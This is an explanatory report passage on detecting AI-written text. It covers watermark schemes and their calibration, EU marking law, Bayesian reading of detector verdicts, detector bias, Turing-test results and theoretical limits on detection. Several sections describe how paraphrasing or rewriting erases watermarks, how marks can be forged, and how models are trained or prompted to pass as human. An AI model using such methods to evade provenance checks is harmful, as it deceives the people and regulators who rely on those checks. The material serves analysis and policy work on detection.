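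The version of SynthID-Text's test that uses a trained scoring program had a more serious problem. No formula gives its false-positive rate, so its operator has to set the cut-off from sample texts, as with an ordinary detector. After Dao and colleagues set the cut-off on web pages, the test worked properly on other pages from the same collection. On human-written Python code, however, all 1,000 keys had false-positive rates above 1.5%, and the average key flagged more than a third of the samples. Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses this version but could not confirm it. Chat also differs a lot from web pages, so a company would need to check its cut-off on real conversations before relying on it.

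For watermarks with a proper formula, Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter cut-off. To keep the combined risk at 1%, they allow a 0.5% chance of drawing a bad key and a 0.5% false-positive rate for a good one. Multiplying the two gives a cut-off of 0.0025%, close to the 0.003% that corresponds to z = 4. With this cut-off, no key had a false-positive rate above 1.5% for any watermark they could test this way. On texts of 1,000 tokens, the stricter cut-off lowered detection by half a percentage point for the green-token scheme and about four points for the simple version of SynthID-Text, and the drop was larger on shorter texts.

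### What editing does to a watermark

Light editing weakens a watermark, and a thorough rewrite usually removes it. In OpenAI's tests of textGrain, the detection rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words had changed.

The drop is so steep partly because each token's score in textGrain depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one token also alters the scores of the next four. If a quarter of the tokens change at random, the chance that a given token and the four before it are all intact is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so roughly three quarters of the signal disappears. If each score depended on only one earlier token, 0.75², or about 56%, of the signal would remain. Using fewer earlier tokens makes the watermark less fragile but causes more bad keys.

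Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, identified another reason. In the older Gumbel-max scheme, the key decides each token completely. textGrain leaves some of the choice random so that the model doesn't give everyone the same answer. They proved that basic textGrain needs more surviving marked tokens for detection than Gumbel-max does. Leaving constants aside, in a 10,000-token text where the model is typically about 90% sure of the next token, their formulas imply that about 10% of the marks must survive for textGrain and about 3% for Gumbel-max. They also built another scheme that keeps some randomness without this loss, so the weakness comes from textGrain's design.

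Watermarks in long texts can withstand more editing. In the strictest version of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, which never uses a red token, someone who knew the divisions could change 200 tokens in a 1,000-token text and create at most 400 red ones. The remaining 600 green tokens would still give a z of 6.3. Paraphrasing by another model weakens a watermark far more, and studies that Nemecek and colleagues review found that watermarks do not survive translation.

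### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, no design can produce a strong watermark. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the text significantly worse.

The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed text is as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make changes that, repeated many times, lead to a wide variety of other good texts. The attacker doesn't need the key. The proof works because a test with few false positives has to leave most possible good answers unmarked, so a text that has changed enough while staying good will probably end up among them. The researchers also removed the marks of three existing schemes for language models, including the green-token one, with only a minor loss of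 quality.

The assumptions are reasonable for an essay or a friendly message, because there are many good ways to write one. They fail when a question has only one good answer, but that answer couldn't carry a watermark anyway. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

Most replies to the theorem accept the proof and dispute its practical importance. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the theorem rules out a permanent watermark without showing that removal is easy for an ordinary user. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose that companies certify how well a watermark works under stated conditions, and update the certificate as the evidence changes, instead of promising that the watermark will withstand everything. Anthropic argues in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it is debatable whether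 a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person rewrites every sentence by hand, but not if a second AI does it.

A watermark could work well against people who don't try to avoid it, such as a student who pastes in a chatbot's essay unchanged, but it is much less useful against a fraudster who expects to be tested.

### Forged marks and unmarked models

An attacker may also want to put a watermark into text that the model didn't write. Someone who has worked out many of the words that a key favours could write a message that passes the test, making an honest person's writing look like AI or a false statement look like a particular company's output. In a study of ways to mark text, the European Commission (2026) includes how hard a mark is to learn and forge in its criteria for reliability. Undetectable watermarks should resist forgery better, since an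 outsider can't learn the pattern. Some schemes also use two keys, so that anyone can check a text with the public one but only the owner of the private one can create the mark.

A watermark can mislead without being forged. If a buyer writes to a seller in Portuguese and Claude translates the messages into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries its watermark. The test correctly detects Claude's text, but the seller is still dealing with a person. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about companies that write their own press releases and have Claude clean them up. Proofread text is less likely to test positive, because most of the words are still the writer's own.

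Many AI texts have no watermark. The software that draws tokens adds the watermarks described so far, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software that leaves them out. To prevent this, researchers have built watermarks into the model's parameters. GaussMark, for example, adds a secret random pattern to some of the parameters. These watermarks are harder to leave out, but anyone who has the parameters can train the model further, which may weaken the watermark.

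### Who watermarks text in late 2026

Google announced in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) that it was extending SynthID to text, and has used the text watermark in Gemini's consumer products since then. Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026 because of new European Union rules.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text worldwide, and users can't turn it off. According to Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers models launched since 2 August 2026 and, by early December, many older ones too. Six of the older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

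OpenAI has been more cautious, describing text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October 2026. It planned to add the textGrain watermark over the following weeks to eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU. Developers elsewhere can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default, so the same model's answers may be watermarked in the EU but not in the US.

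The seller can't run either company's test. Anthropic offers its test to regulators, the police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and some businesses, and OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations. OpenAI says it hasn't opened its test to everyone because the test might miss watermarks or give false positives. Limited access also makes the accuracy of both tests hard to check. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to publish their settings and to release matching texts with and without the watermark.

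Companies often attach signed information about a file's origin to images and audio, using a common standard called C2PA. OpenAI combines this with an invisible watermark in its images (InfoQ, 2026). A chat message copied from one app to another has no file to attach this information to.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art. These qualifications matter for text because no known method could meet an absolute standard of robustness.

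The law doesn't prescribe a technique, and Silicon Canals stresses there is no single EU watermark. A voluntary code of practice from the European Commission adds some detail, and about 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Under the code, signatories can use watermarking as one way to mark text, and they commit to providing a means of detection. According to United Nations University, the code's glossary excludes texts of under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, which would leave out nearly every individual chat message.

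A separate duty, more relevant to conversations, is to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, according to the law firm DLA Piper's (2026) account of the Commission's guidelines of 20 July. Disclosure would help the seller if the buyer were an honest company's purchasing bot, but a fraudster who has told an AI to pose as a person is unlikely to comply.

Companies that publish AI text have a narrower duty to label it for readers. Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, notes that the duty generally covers only published text that informs the public about matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. An article without a label may therefore still contain text written by AI.

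Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems new to the market had to comply with the marking rules from that day. The 2026 amendment to the Act gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add marking, and that deadline has also passed. Morgan Lewis (2026), also a law firm, points out that the extension did not postpone the duties of companies that use AI systems, such as labelling deepfakes and public-interest text.

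### Finding a mark and not finding one

If a well-calibrated test finds a watermark in a long passage, this is strong evidence that a particular company's model produced or processed the words. An ordinary detector can only indicate that a text resembles AI writing in general. The watermark doesn't show whether the model wrote the whole text or translated or heavily edited it. The chance that the result is a false alarm also depends on how common AI writing is among the texts tested.

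Each company's test detects only that company's watermark. Someone who doesn't know which AI a buyer might be using would have to try every company's test, and the false positives would add up. With 20 independent tests that each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, about 18% of human texts would be flagged at least once.

The absence of a mark is much weaker evidence. Suppose the seller has a single 25-token message from the buyer, and thinks the buyer is equally likely to be a human or an AI with the watermark from the worked example. The test would miss 83% of the AI's messages of this length, so a negative result lowers the chance that the buyer is an AI only from 50% to about 45%. With 400 tokens, the test would almost never miss the same watermark, so a negative result would nearly rule that AI out. It still wouldn't rule out an AI with another company's watermark or no watermark, or one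 whose messages someone had reworded.

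## What a verdict is worth in a particular case

How likely a verdict such as "this partner is AI" is to be right depends on the judge's detection rate, its false-positive rate, and the base rate, which is the share of AI among all the cases. The first two rates aren't enough without the base rate, because they describe how a judge treats cases whose source is already known.

### From error rates to a probability

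In Epoch AI's test, the detector Originality.ai caught 82% of the AI passages that imitated a human author and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the human passages. If AI wrote 5% of a set of 10,000 texts, a detector with those rates would flag 410 of the 500 AI texts and 361 of the 9,500 human ones, so only 53% of its flags would be right.

The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule. If b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

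P(AI, given a flag) = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

The top of the fraction is the share of texts that the judge flags correctly, and the bottom is the share that it flags, correctly or not. The table applies the rule to Originality.ai's two rates.

| Base rate | Flagged texts that are AI | Unflagged texts that are AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 53% | 1% |
| 24% | 87% | 6% |
| 50% | 96% | 16% |

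The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI by D/F, which is about 22 here. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which a flag raises to about 22 to 19, or 53%.

This calculation is still needed when a detector gives a score such as "98% AI". Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that such a number may be the share of sentences that look like AI, a rank among other texts or a rescaled score. None of these is the probability that AI wrote the text. A company that converted its scores into probabilities would still have to assume a base rate. If it assumed an equal mix of human and AI essays, the probabilities would be too high for a class in which few students use AI.

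### Estimating the base rate

The base rate of AI text differs greatly between settings. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share ranged from 11.6% on the most widely linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines applications to an American master's programme that prohibited AI. In 2025, GPTZero labelled 29% of the essays AI-written with high confidence, and 56% of applicants had submitted at least one such essay.

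The share of texts that a detector flags is not itself the base rate, because some flags are false and some AI texts go unflagged. If f is the share flagged, the corrected estimate is

b = (f − F) / (D − F)

For example, if Originality.ai flagged 8% of the posts on a forum, its rates above would imply that AI wrote about 5.4% of them. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate correction, with error rates that vary by language, length and type of site.

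The bicycle seller has no such figure for buyers and can only try several plausible ones. Base rates of 1% and 24% give probabilities of 18% and 87% after a flag, so the flag alone may not show whether the buyer is an AI. AI is presumably more common among buyers who send strange replies than among buyers in general, so the base rate is higher if a strange reply prompted the test. But if the reply seemed strange because it was stiff and formal, the detector may have flagged it for the same reason, and raising the base rate would then count the same evidence twice.

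### When a test finds no errors

If a detector never flagged human writing, every flag would be right, but no test can prove that its false-positive rate is zero. After no errors on n independent human-written texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. This "rule of three" holds because a detector with a false-positive rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors on n such texts, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

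Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but their false-positive rates could still be about 0.6%, or about 600 false flags in 100,000 human texts. This matters most when AI text is rare. Pangram caught 90% of the AI imitations. If 1% of the texts it checked were AI-written, all of its flags would be right with a false-positive rate of zero, but only about 60% would be right with a rate of 0.6%.

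At the extreme, if the five passages by each author in Epoch AI's test always received the same verdict, the test would amount to only 99 independent cases and the limit would rise to about 3%.

Larger tests estimate the false-positive rate more precisely. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two (about 10 per 100,000) as AI-written. This is strong evidence that the rate is very low on ordinary web pages, though it may be higher on other kinds of text.

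### When a human verdict points the wrong way

A verdict from an untrained person is usually much weaker evidence than one from a good detector. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, interrogators called GPT-4 an AI 46% of the time and real people 33% of the time. An "AI" verdict therefore multiplies the odds that the partner is an AI by only about 1.4, which would raise a 5% probability to 7%, or a 50% probability to 58%.

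Some verdicts are evidence for the opposite conclusion. In the three-party games against GPT-4.5 with a persona, interrogators picked the AI as the human 73% of the time, so the witness they picked was usually the AI. The same can happen with a single witness. The students who read Jones and Bergen's earlier transcripts called the most convincing version of GPT-4 an AI 22% of the time, but they called real people AIs 42% of the time. If half the witnesses were AI, an "AI" verdict from one of these students would lower the probability that the witness was an AI from 50% to 34%.

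Interrogators picked correctly 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 without the persona, so reversing every human verdict would be a mistake. The seller doesn't know which kind of AI a buyer might be, so they can't tell whether to trust a friend's impression or reverse it. The friend's impression should therefore hardly change the seller's opinion either way.

### Why an average error rate may not fit the writer

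In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the human-written fiction but only 1% of the human-written blog posts. It also caught a larger share of the AI fiction than of the AI blog posts. If 5% of the texts in each genre were AI-written, a flag would be right about 34% of the time for fiction and 78% for blog posts, although the blog figure is based on only two false positives.

The best-known evidence that detectors' error rates differ between groups of writers comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-grade pupils. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the narrower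 range of words that people tend to use in a second language, which makes their text more predictable (lower in perplexity). When they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average rate fell to 12%.

These figures shouldn't be applied to current commercial detectors. Most of the seven detectors tested relied on GPT-2, the samples were small, and the two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' native language.

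Later results for detectors built or sold for assessing essays are more reassuring, but some come from the detectors' developers. According to Chambers and Kelley's *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported that the detector wrongly flagged non-native writers more often than native writers only in texts under 300 words. Schnell describes a study of essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, in which detectors the researchers had built for that test showed no bias against non-native writers. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that carefully developed detectors need not have this bias.

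Isley and colleagues provide more independent evidence, although GPTZero gave them free access to its software. They found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. It wrongly flagged so few people overall that they could have missed a moderate difference, but not one as large as that found in 2023.

Detectors that anyone can download have a less consistent record. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 of them on 41,743 essays by American school pupils. Most flagged English learners' essays more often than other pupils' essays, but the effect was both statistically significant and sizeable in only four. Differences by gender, ethnicity and family income were mostly small and varied in direction.

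Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, also found large differences between detectors. They ran 13 open detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 that non-native academics had sent to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. The false-positive rate ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple method based on word predictability. Corrections by native-speaking editors raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% but lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. The author and content stayed the same, so the rates changed because of the wording.

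Non-native writers are not always the most likely to be wrongly flagged. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that detectors flagged academic prose and formal essays by native speakers most often, and dialect and non-native writing least. In Chambers and Kelley's test of a 2019 detector, the false-positive rate was 1.9% for Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% for other posts. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, suggests that the conditions in which people write also affect verdicts, so some of these differences may not come from the writers.

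A detector's cut-off may also fail when the language changes. Visokay and colleagues set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. One widely downloaded detector flagged 81% of human passages in Kazakh, according to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026).

A teacher could estimate a student's false-positive rate by running the detector on work the student wrote under supervision. This can reveal a high rate but can't rule one out, because even if none of ten essays is flagged, the student's rate could still be about 26%. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) argues that assessors generally don't know how each student writes, so any useful detector that uses only the text must falsely accuse some students. The rate of false accusations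 depends on how much students' writing overlaps with AI text. The argument doesn't show that this overlap is large, and Pangram's results on old web pages suggest that it can be very small.

### Combining judges and evidence

If two judges' errors are independent, the seller can multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each verdict. At a base rate of 5%, one flag from a detector with Originality.ai's error rates raises the probability to 53%, and a flag from a second, equally accurate and independent detector raises it to 96%. If the second detector always repeats the first one's verdict, the probability stays at 53%. If it repeats half of the first one's false flags, and their correct flags are independent, the probability rises to about 65%.

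Visokay and colleagues measured how far detectors' errors overlap. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Binoculars and the open version of Pangram flagged the same 5,278 pages as AI, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But they tended to miss the same AI texts, so their agreement that a text was AI was more informative than their agreement that it was human. The overlap was greater between two detectors from the same company. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open version had missed, but only 4% of those the open version had caught.

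Detectors can also share false positives. Liang and colleagues' seven detectors all flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, they would all have flagged about three of the same essays at most. The detectors may have been responding to the same predictable wording, so their agreement would have been weaker evidence against a student than it seemed.

*FIBER* (2026) explains, about a vote among 14 detectors, that a simple majority vote gives a bad detector as much weight as a good one. Six of Park and colleagues' 13 detectors each flagged at least 88% of the human manuscripts as AI, so one more flag from the other seven would often have been enough for a majority. The expert readers' votes on magazine articles worked much better because most of the readers were accurate.

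Testing several texts by one person separately creates more chances for a false accusation. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.1–0.3% of application essays written before ChatGPT, but because each applicant had sent about five, 0.5–1.4% of applicants had at least one essay flagged. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts, the rates rose to 1.0–1.6% of essays and 4.7–6.8% of applicants. These applicant rates are close to what independent errors would produce, so two flagged essays by the same applicant are much stronger evidence than one. Chat messages are too short to test separately, so the seller should test them all together.

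A watermark test is useful alongside a detector because it looks for a keyed pattern, not a style, so a person who happens to write like an AI should be no more likely than anyone else to trigger it. Suppose a third of AI texts carry a particular watermark, and the test finds 39% of those but also flags 1% of unmarked texts. If a detector's flag has already raised the probability that the writer is an AI to 53%, finding the watermark would raise it to about 94%, while not finding it would lower it only to about 50%. But both tests could also flag a person who uses a chatbot to translate.

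Schnell points out that asking more questions can also provide new evidence. A teacher can ask a student to explain an example or apply the argument to a new case, and can look at drafts and notes. This evidence can be wrong too, since a nervous student may explain their own work badly, but its errors are unlikely to be the same as a detector's.

### Matching the decision to the cost of an error

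How probable AI has to be before someone acts depends on the cost of each mistake. Let H be the cost of acting against a human, A the cost of failing to act against an AI, and P the probability that the case is AI. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − P)H and not acting has an expected cost of PA, so acting is better when

P > H / (H + A)

If the seller thinks that bothering a real buyer with an extra question is a quarter as bad as being deceived by an AI, the question is worth asking once the probability that the buyer is an AI exceeds 20%. If a school considers a false accusation 19 times as bad as a missed case, it needs a probability above 95% before making an accusation. A probability of 53% after a flag is therefore high enough for the seller to ask but too low for the school to accuse.

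The harm done by each kind of error also determines how strong the evidence must be. With a base rate of 5%, the school needs evidence that multiplies the odds by at least 361. One flag from a detector with Originality.ai's error rates multiplies them by about 22. Two independent flags would multiply them by about 466, but only if the detectors' error rates also hold for that student's writing.

When little is at stake, a precaution that works against both humans and AIs may be better than a verdict. Someone selling a bicycle can insist on payment before handing it over, which protects against dishonest people as well as bots. A forum moderator can remove spam without deciding whether a person or an AI wrote it.

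A serious accusation requires more than a high probability that AI produced the text. Schnell notes that a school must also establish what the student did and whether it broke the rules, since the student may have used a permitted grammar tool. Garland argues that detector scores should never be the only evidence of misconduct. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* favours training and rules agreed by the whole institution over banning detectors. These recommendations are compatible because a school can use a detector's flag to decide which cases to investigate without treating it as proof.

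Private suspicions can also do harm, and the people suspected have no chance to respond. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, five admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written. The penalty remained after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for GPTZero's verdict. Four of the five officers rated all 100 essays. As a group, the officers were only moderately good at recognising AI writing, with an AUROC of 0.70.

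When the evidence is too weak to justify acting and gathering more would take too much effort, it may be best not to reach a verdict. The teacher can then mark the essay as it stands, and the seller can continue with the usual precautions. The teacher should not record the essay as "possibly AI", because a later reader could treat that note as new evidence against the student.

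## Whether AI becomes harder to identify as models improve

When little besides the AI model has changed, people have usually been worse at telling the newer model from a human, though not always by a clear margin. The best automated judges have so far remained accurate as models have improved, and AI text still differs measurably from human text.

People's accuracy, automated judges' accuracy and how much information the text contains about its source can change independently. Zhao and colleagues measured all three with the same design, and only the model judges improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The statistical program's accuracy fell by about 6 points (95% interval 0.4 to 11.2), so GPT-5's answers probably contained less of the information that the program could use, but a program with more features might have found other differences.

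### Results for successive models

The table shows the share of correct verdicts for earlier and later models. For two-party chat, Binoculars and Pangram, it instead shows the share of AI cases that the judge recognised as AI.

| Judge and test | Earlier model | Later model | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, two-party chat | GPT-3.5: 50% | GPT-4: 46% | Nothing |
| People, three-party chat, no persona | GPT-4o: 79% | GPT-4.5: 64% | Nothing |
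| People, 15-minute three-party chat, persona | LLaMa-3.1: 44% | GPT-5: 41% | Developer |
| Online workers, three-party chat, persona | GPT-4.5: 24% | GPT-5: 41% | Time limit, participants |
| People reading short answers | GPT-4: 72–77% | GPT-5: 55–65% | Human answers |
| Model judging its own short answers | GPT-4: 28–65% | GPT-5: 90–91% | Judge, human answers |
| Model judging the same old chats | GPT-4 as judge: 48% | GPT-5.5 as judge: 76% | Only the judge changed |
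| Statistical program, short answers | GPT-4: 98.3% | GPT-5: 92.5% | Human answers |
| Binoculars | ChatGPT: over 90% | GPT-5.2 and others: 42% of essays | Texts, false-positive rate |
| Pangram, plain prompts | GPT-4.1 and others: 97–99% | GPT-5.5 and others: 100% | Texts, detector version |

The fairest comparisons are between models in the same experiment. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games without a persona, interrogators did about 15 points worse against GPT-4.5 than against GPT-4o, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 25 points. The other two comparisons are inconclusive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by only 4 points in two-party chat, with about 100 games for each model. In the 15-minute games, GPT-5 did 3 points better than LLaMa, which is about a year older, but the interval runs from 8 points worse to 14 points better.

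In *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, Popular AI (2026) urges caution in ranking the models because GPT-4o never had the persona in the three-party games. Its low win rate therefore reflects one combination of model and prompt, and doesn't show how convincing the model could be.

People identified GPT-5 as AI more often than GPT-4.5, but in longer games with different participants, so this doesn't show that AI has become easier to recognise. LLaMa played in both experiments with the same persona, so comparing each model with it roughly corrects for these differences. Among online workers, GPT-4.5's win rate was 11 percentage points above LLaMa's in the five-minute games, and GPT-5's was 3 points above LLaMa's in the 15-minute games. This suggests that GPT-5 was 8 points less convincing than GPT-4.5, but the 95% interval runs from 23 points less to 8 points more. Jones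 and Bergen chose the persona because it worked well with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, and a different one might have suited GPT-5 better.

The drop among people who read short answers is better evidence of a decline, since only the human answers changed besides the model.

Models may also become harder to identify in languages where people expect them to make mistakes. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. At the end of the 36 games, judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Their verdicts during the games were no better, with 66 right and 70 wrong. With so few games, the true accuracy of definite final verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 67%. The results show that Finnish did little to help judges identify the AI, but without an older model for comparison,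 they don't show whether it used to help more.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) argues that it may become harder for models to pass as human as people learn better ways to question them, citing evidence that experienced judges and those familiar with language models do better. In Jones and Bergen's later experiments, that advantage was inconsistent or absent.

### Why some detectors fall behind

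A fixed detector can become outdated as models improve, and Binoculars probably has. Its two results in the table are not strictly comparable, but the choice of texts alone probably doesn't explain the fall from over 90% to 42%, especially since the later test allowed far more false positives, which should have raised its detection rate.

Developers can retrain a commercial detector on text from new models, so its accuracy need not fall. Pangram's two results come from different versions of the product. They suggest that its developers have kept up with plain AI prose, but not that the original version would have kept up. A retrained detector may still do worse after each new model comes out, until its developers have collected enough examples.

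Language models have clearly improved as judges on Hager and colleagues' benchmark, but the AI witnesses were the same each time, so this doesn't show whether new witnesses are harder to identify. If judges and witnesses both improved, accuracy could stay the same. The seven chatbots that Agarwal describes did very badly, but without an earlier test of the same kind, their result can't show a decline.

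None of the comparisons in the table includes text from a model released in the second half of 2026, so the table doesn't show how well people, or detectors retrained since then, identify the newest models.

### Why a better model may not sound more human

After its initial training on human text, a better model should also imitate people better, because predicting that text well means assigning each word a probability close to how often people write it. Its later training as an assistant, however, rewards clear, polite and complete answers, and people chatting with strangers often write very differently. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics or programming while its ordinary style remains easy to recognise.

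A prompt can change a model's style without making the model more capable. The persona made more difference to GPT-4.5's win rate than the upgrade from GPT-4o did. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the image-caption study, also found that the captioning model with the higher standard score was easier to recognise.

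*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of size and assistant training on nine open-weight models. Each model wrote one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating a particular user or, on Bluesky, a group of similar accounts. The researchers then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and AI replies and tested it on replies it had not seen.

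When the prompt included a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B without assistant training were harder to detect than the versions with it. Llama 3.1 70B's replies were no more human-like than those of Llama 3.1 8B, even though it has nearly nine times as many parameters.

Pagan and colleagues also tried to make the replies more human-like with better prompts, further training and selection among 20 candidate replies. Together, these lowered the classifier's accuracy to 70–80% and shrank the gap between models with and without assistant training. Emotional tone remained one of the clearest differences between AI and human replies. The replies that were hardest to detect also tended to be less similar in meaning to what the real user wrote. This is a problem for researchers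 who want to simulate people's opinions, but probably not for fraudsters, whose messages don't have to match what a real person said.

The evidence on size comes from one family of models, the largest of which was much smaller than LLaMa-3.1-405B, which did well in live chat when given a persona. The classifier also had an advantage over human judges because it was trained on labelled replies. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to distinguish real Reddit discussions from AI-generated ones, and Pagan and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can mistake AI discussions for real ones. The description of the user hardly affected the classifier and sometimes made the replies easier to detect, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona had a large effect on people. A persona may mostly change the features that people notice, such as slang, leaving others that a program can detect.

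### Training a model to seem human

Developers can also train a model specifically to seem more human, as *HAL* did in January 2026. The paper condensed GPT-5's explanations of its verdicts on Jones and Bergen's transcripts into 16 traits, such as brief, casual replies and small typos. GPT-5 then rated dialogues from 1 to 5 on each trait. Each dialogue's human-likeness score was a weighted sum of its ratings, with the weights fitted to separate the human witnesses from the AI ones.

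This score classified about 77% of single dialogues correctly, compared with 65% when GPT-5 picked the human from each pair. It also worked on 146 medical conversations from another study, with an AUROC of 0.91, although the AI there was GPT-3.5, an older model.

The researchers generated 12,600 dialogues between doctors and patients, scored them, and trained seven open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Training raised the models' scores, but the larger models did not consistently improve more than the smaller ones.

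The researchers also asked people to judge the models, because a higher score could mean only that a model had learned to produce what the rating program scored highly. Sixty-nine participants played a doctor, chatted with two AI patients and said which seemed more human, for a total of 326 comparisons. The win rate was 61.8% for the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, 53.6% for the untrained version and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Only 108 of the comparisons were between the trained and untrained versions, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance. No human played the patient, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model could pass as a person.

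In the dialogues that *HAL* generated for training, the score also followed general ability only loosely. LLaMa-3.1-405B had the highest average, −2.7, ahead of the newer and more capable GPT-5 at −3.7. GPT-4.1 had the lowest, −5.4, while GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller version, averaged −4.0. The score gave its largest weight to brief, casual replies, so these results may mainly reflect how much each model tends to explain.

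*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* found a closer link between capability and imitation. In 2,160 trials, language models tried to pass as other models, and their rankings broadly resembled those from conventional tests, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently near the top. This is compatible with the other results, because these models were instructed to imitate something, and a more capable model may be better at that even if its usual style is no more human. The result is only indirect evidence about Turing tests, since the models were imitating other AIs rather than people.

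### A limit on every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves that no detector can do well if human and AI text are similar enough. The paper measures the difference by the total variation distance (TV), which runs from 0 when the two sources produce every text equally often to 1 when they never produce the same text. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' probabilities of producing each possible text.

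Suppose the bicycle seller asks which day suits the buyer, and only three answers are possible. The percentages are invented.

| Answer | Human buyers | AI buyers |
|---|---|---|
| "tues" | 50% | 20% |
| "Tuesday" | 30% | 30% |
| "Tuesday works well for me" | 20% | 50% |

The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so TV is 0.3. A detector that flags only the longest answer has a detection rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The gap between those rates is also 0.3, the largest any rule can achieve.

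In general, a detector's detection rate can't exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. The highest curve that this limit allows starts at a detection rate of TV, rises in step with the false-positive rate until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under it gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

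For example, with a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. The last column shows the highest possible detection rate when the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Even the best detector may not reach these limits. For the three answers above, the theorem allows an AUROC of up to 0.755, but the best possible detector would reach only about 0.70.

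The theorem doesn't show that TV is small or falling. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models come closer to human text, which they say is hard to verify because there are too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities. As evidence, they report that larger neural networks learned the true probabilities more accurately in an artificial language with three-token texts. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text, after replacing every token with one of five group labels so that they could count the sequences. The larger versions were closer to the human text.

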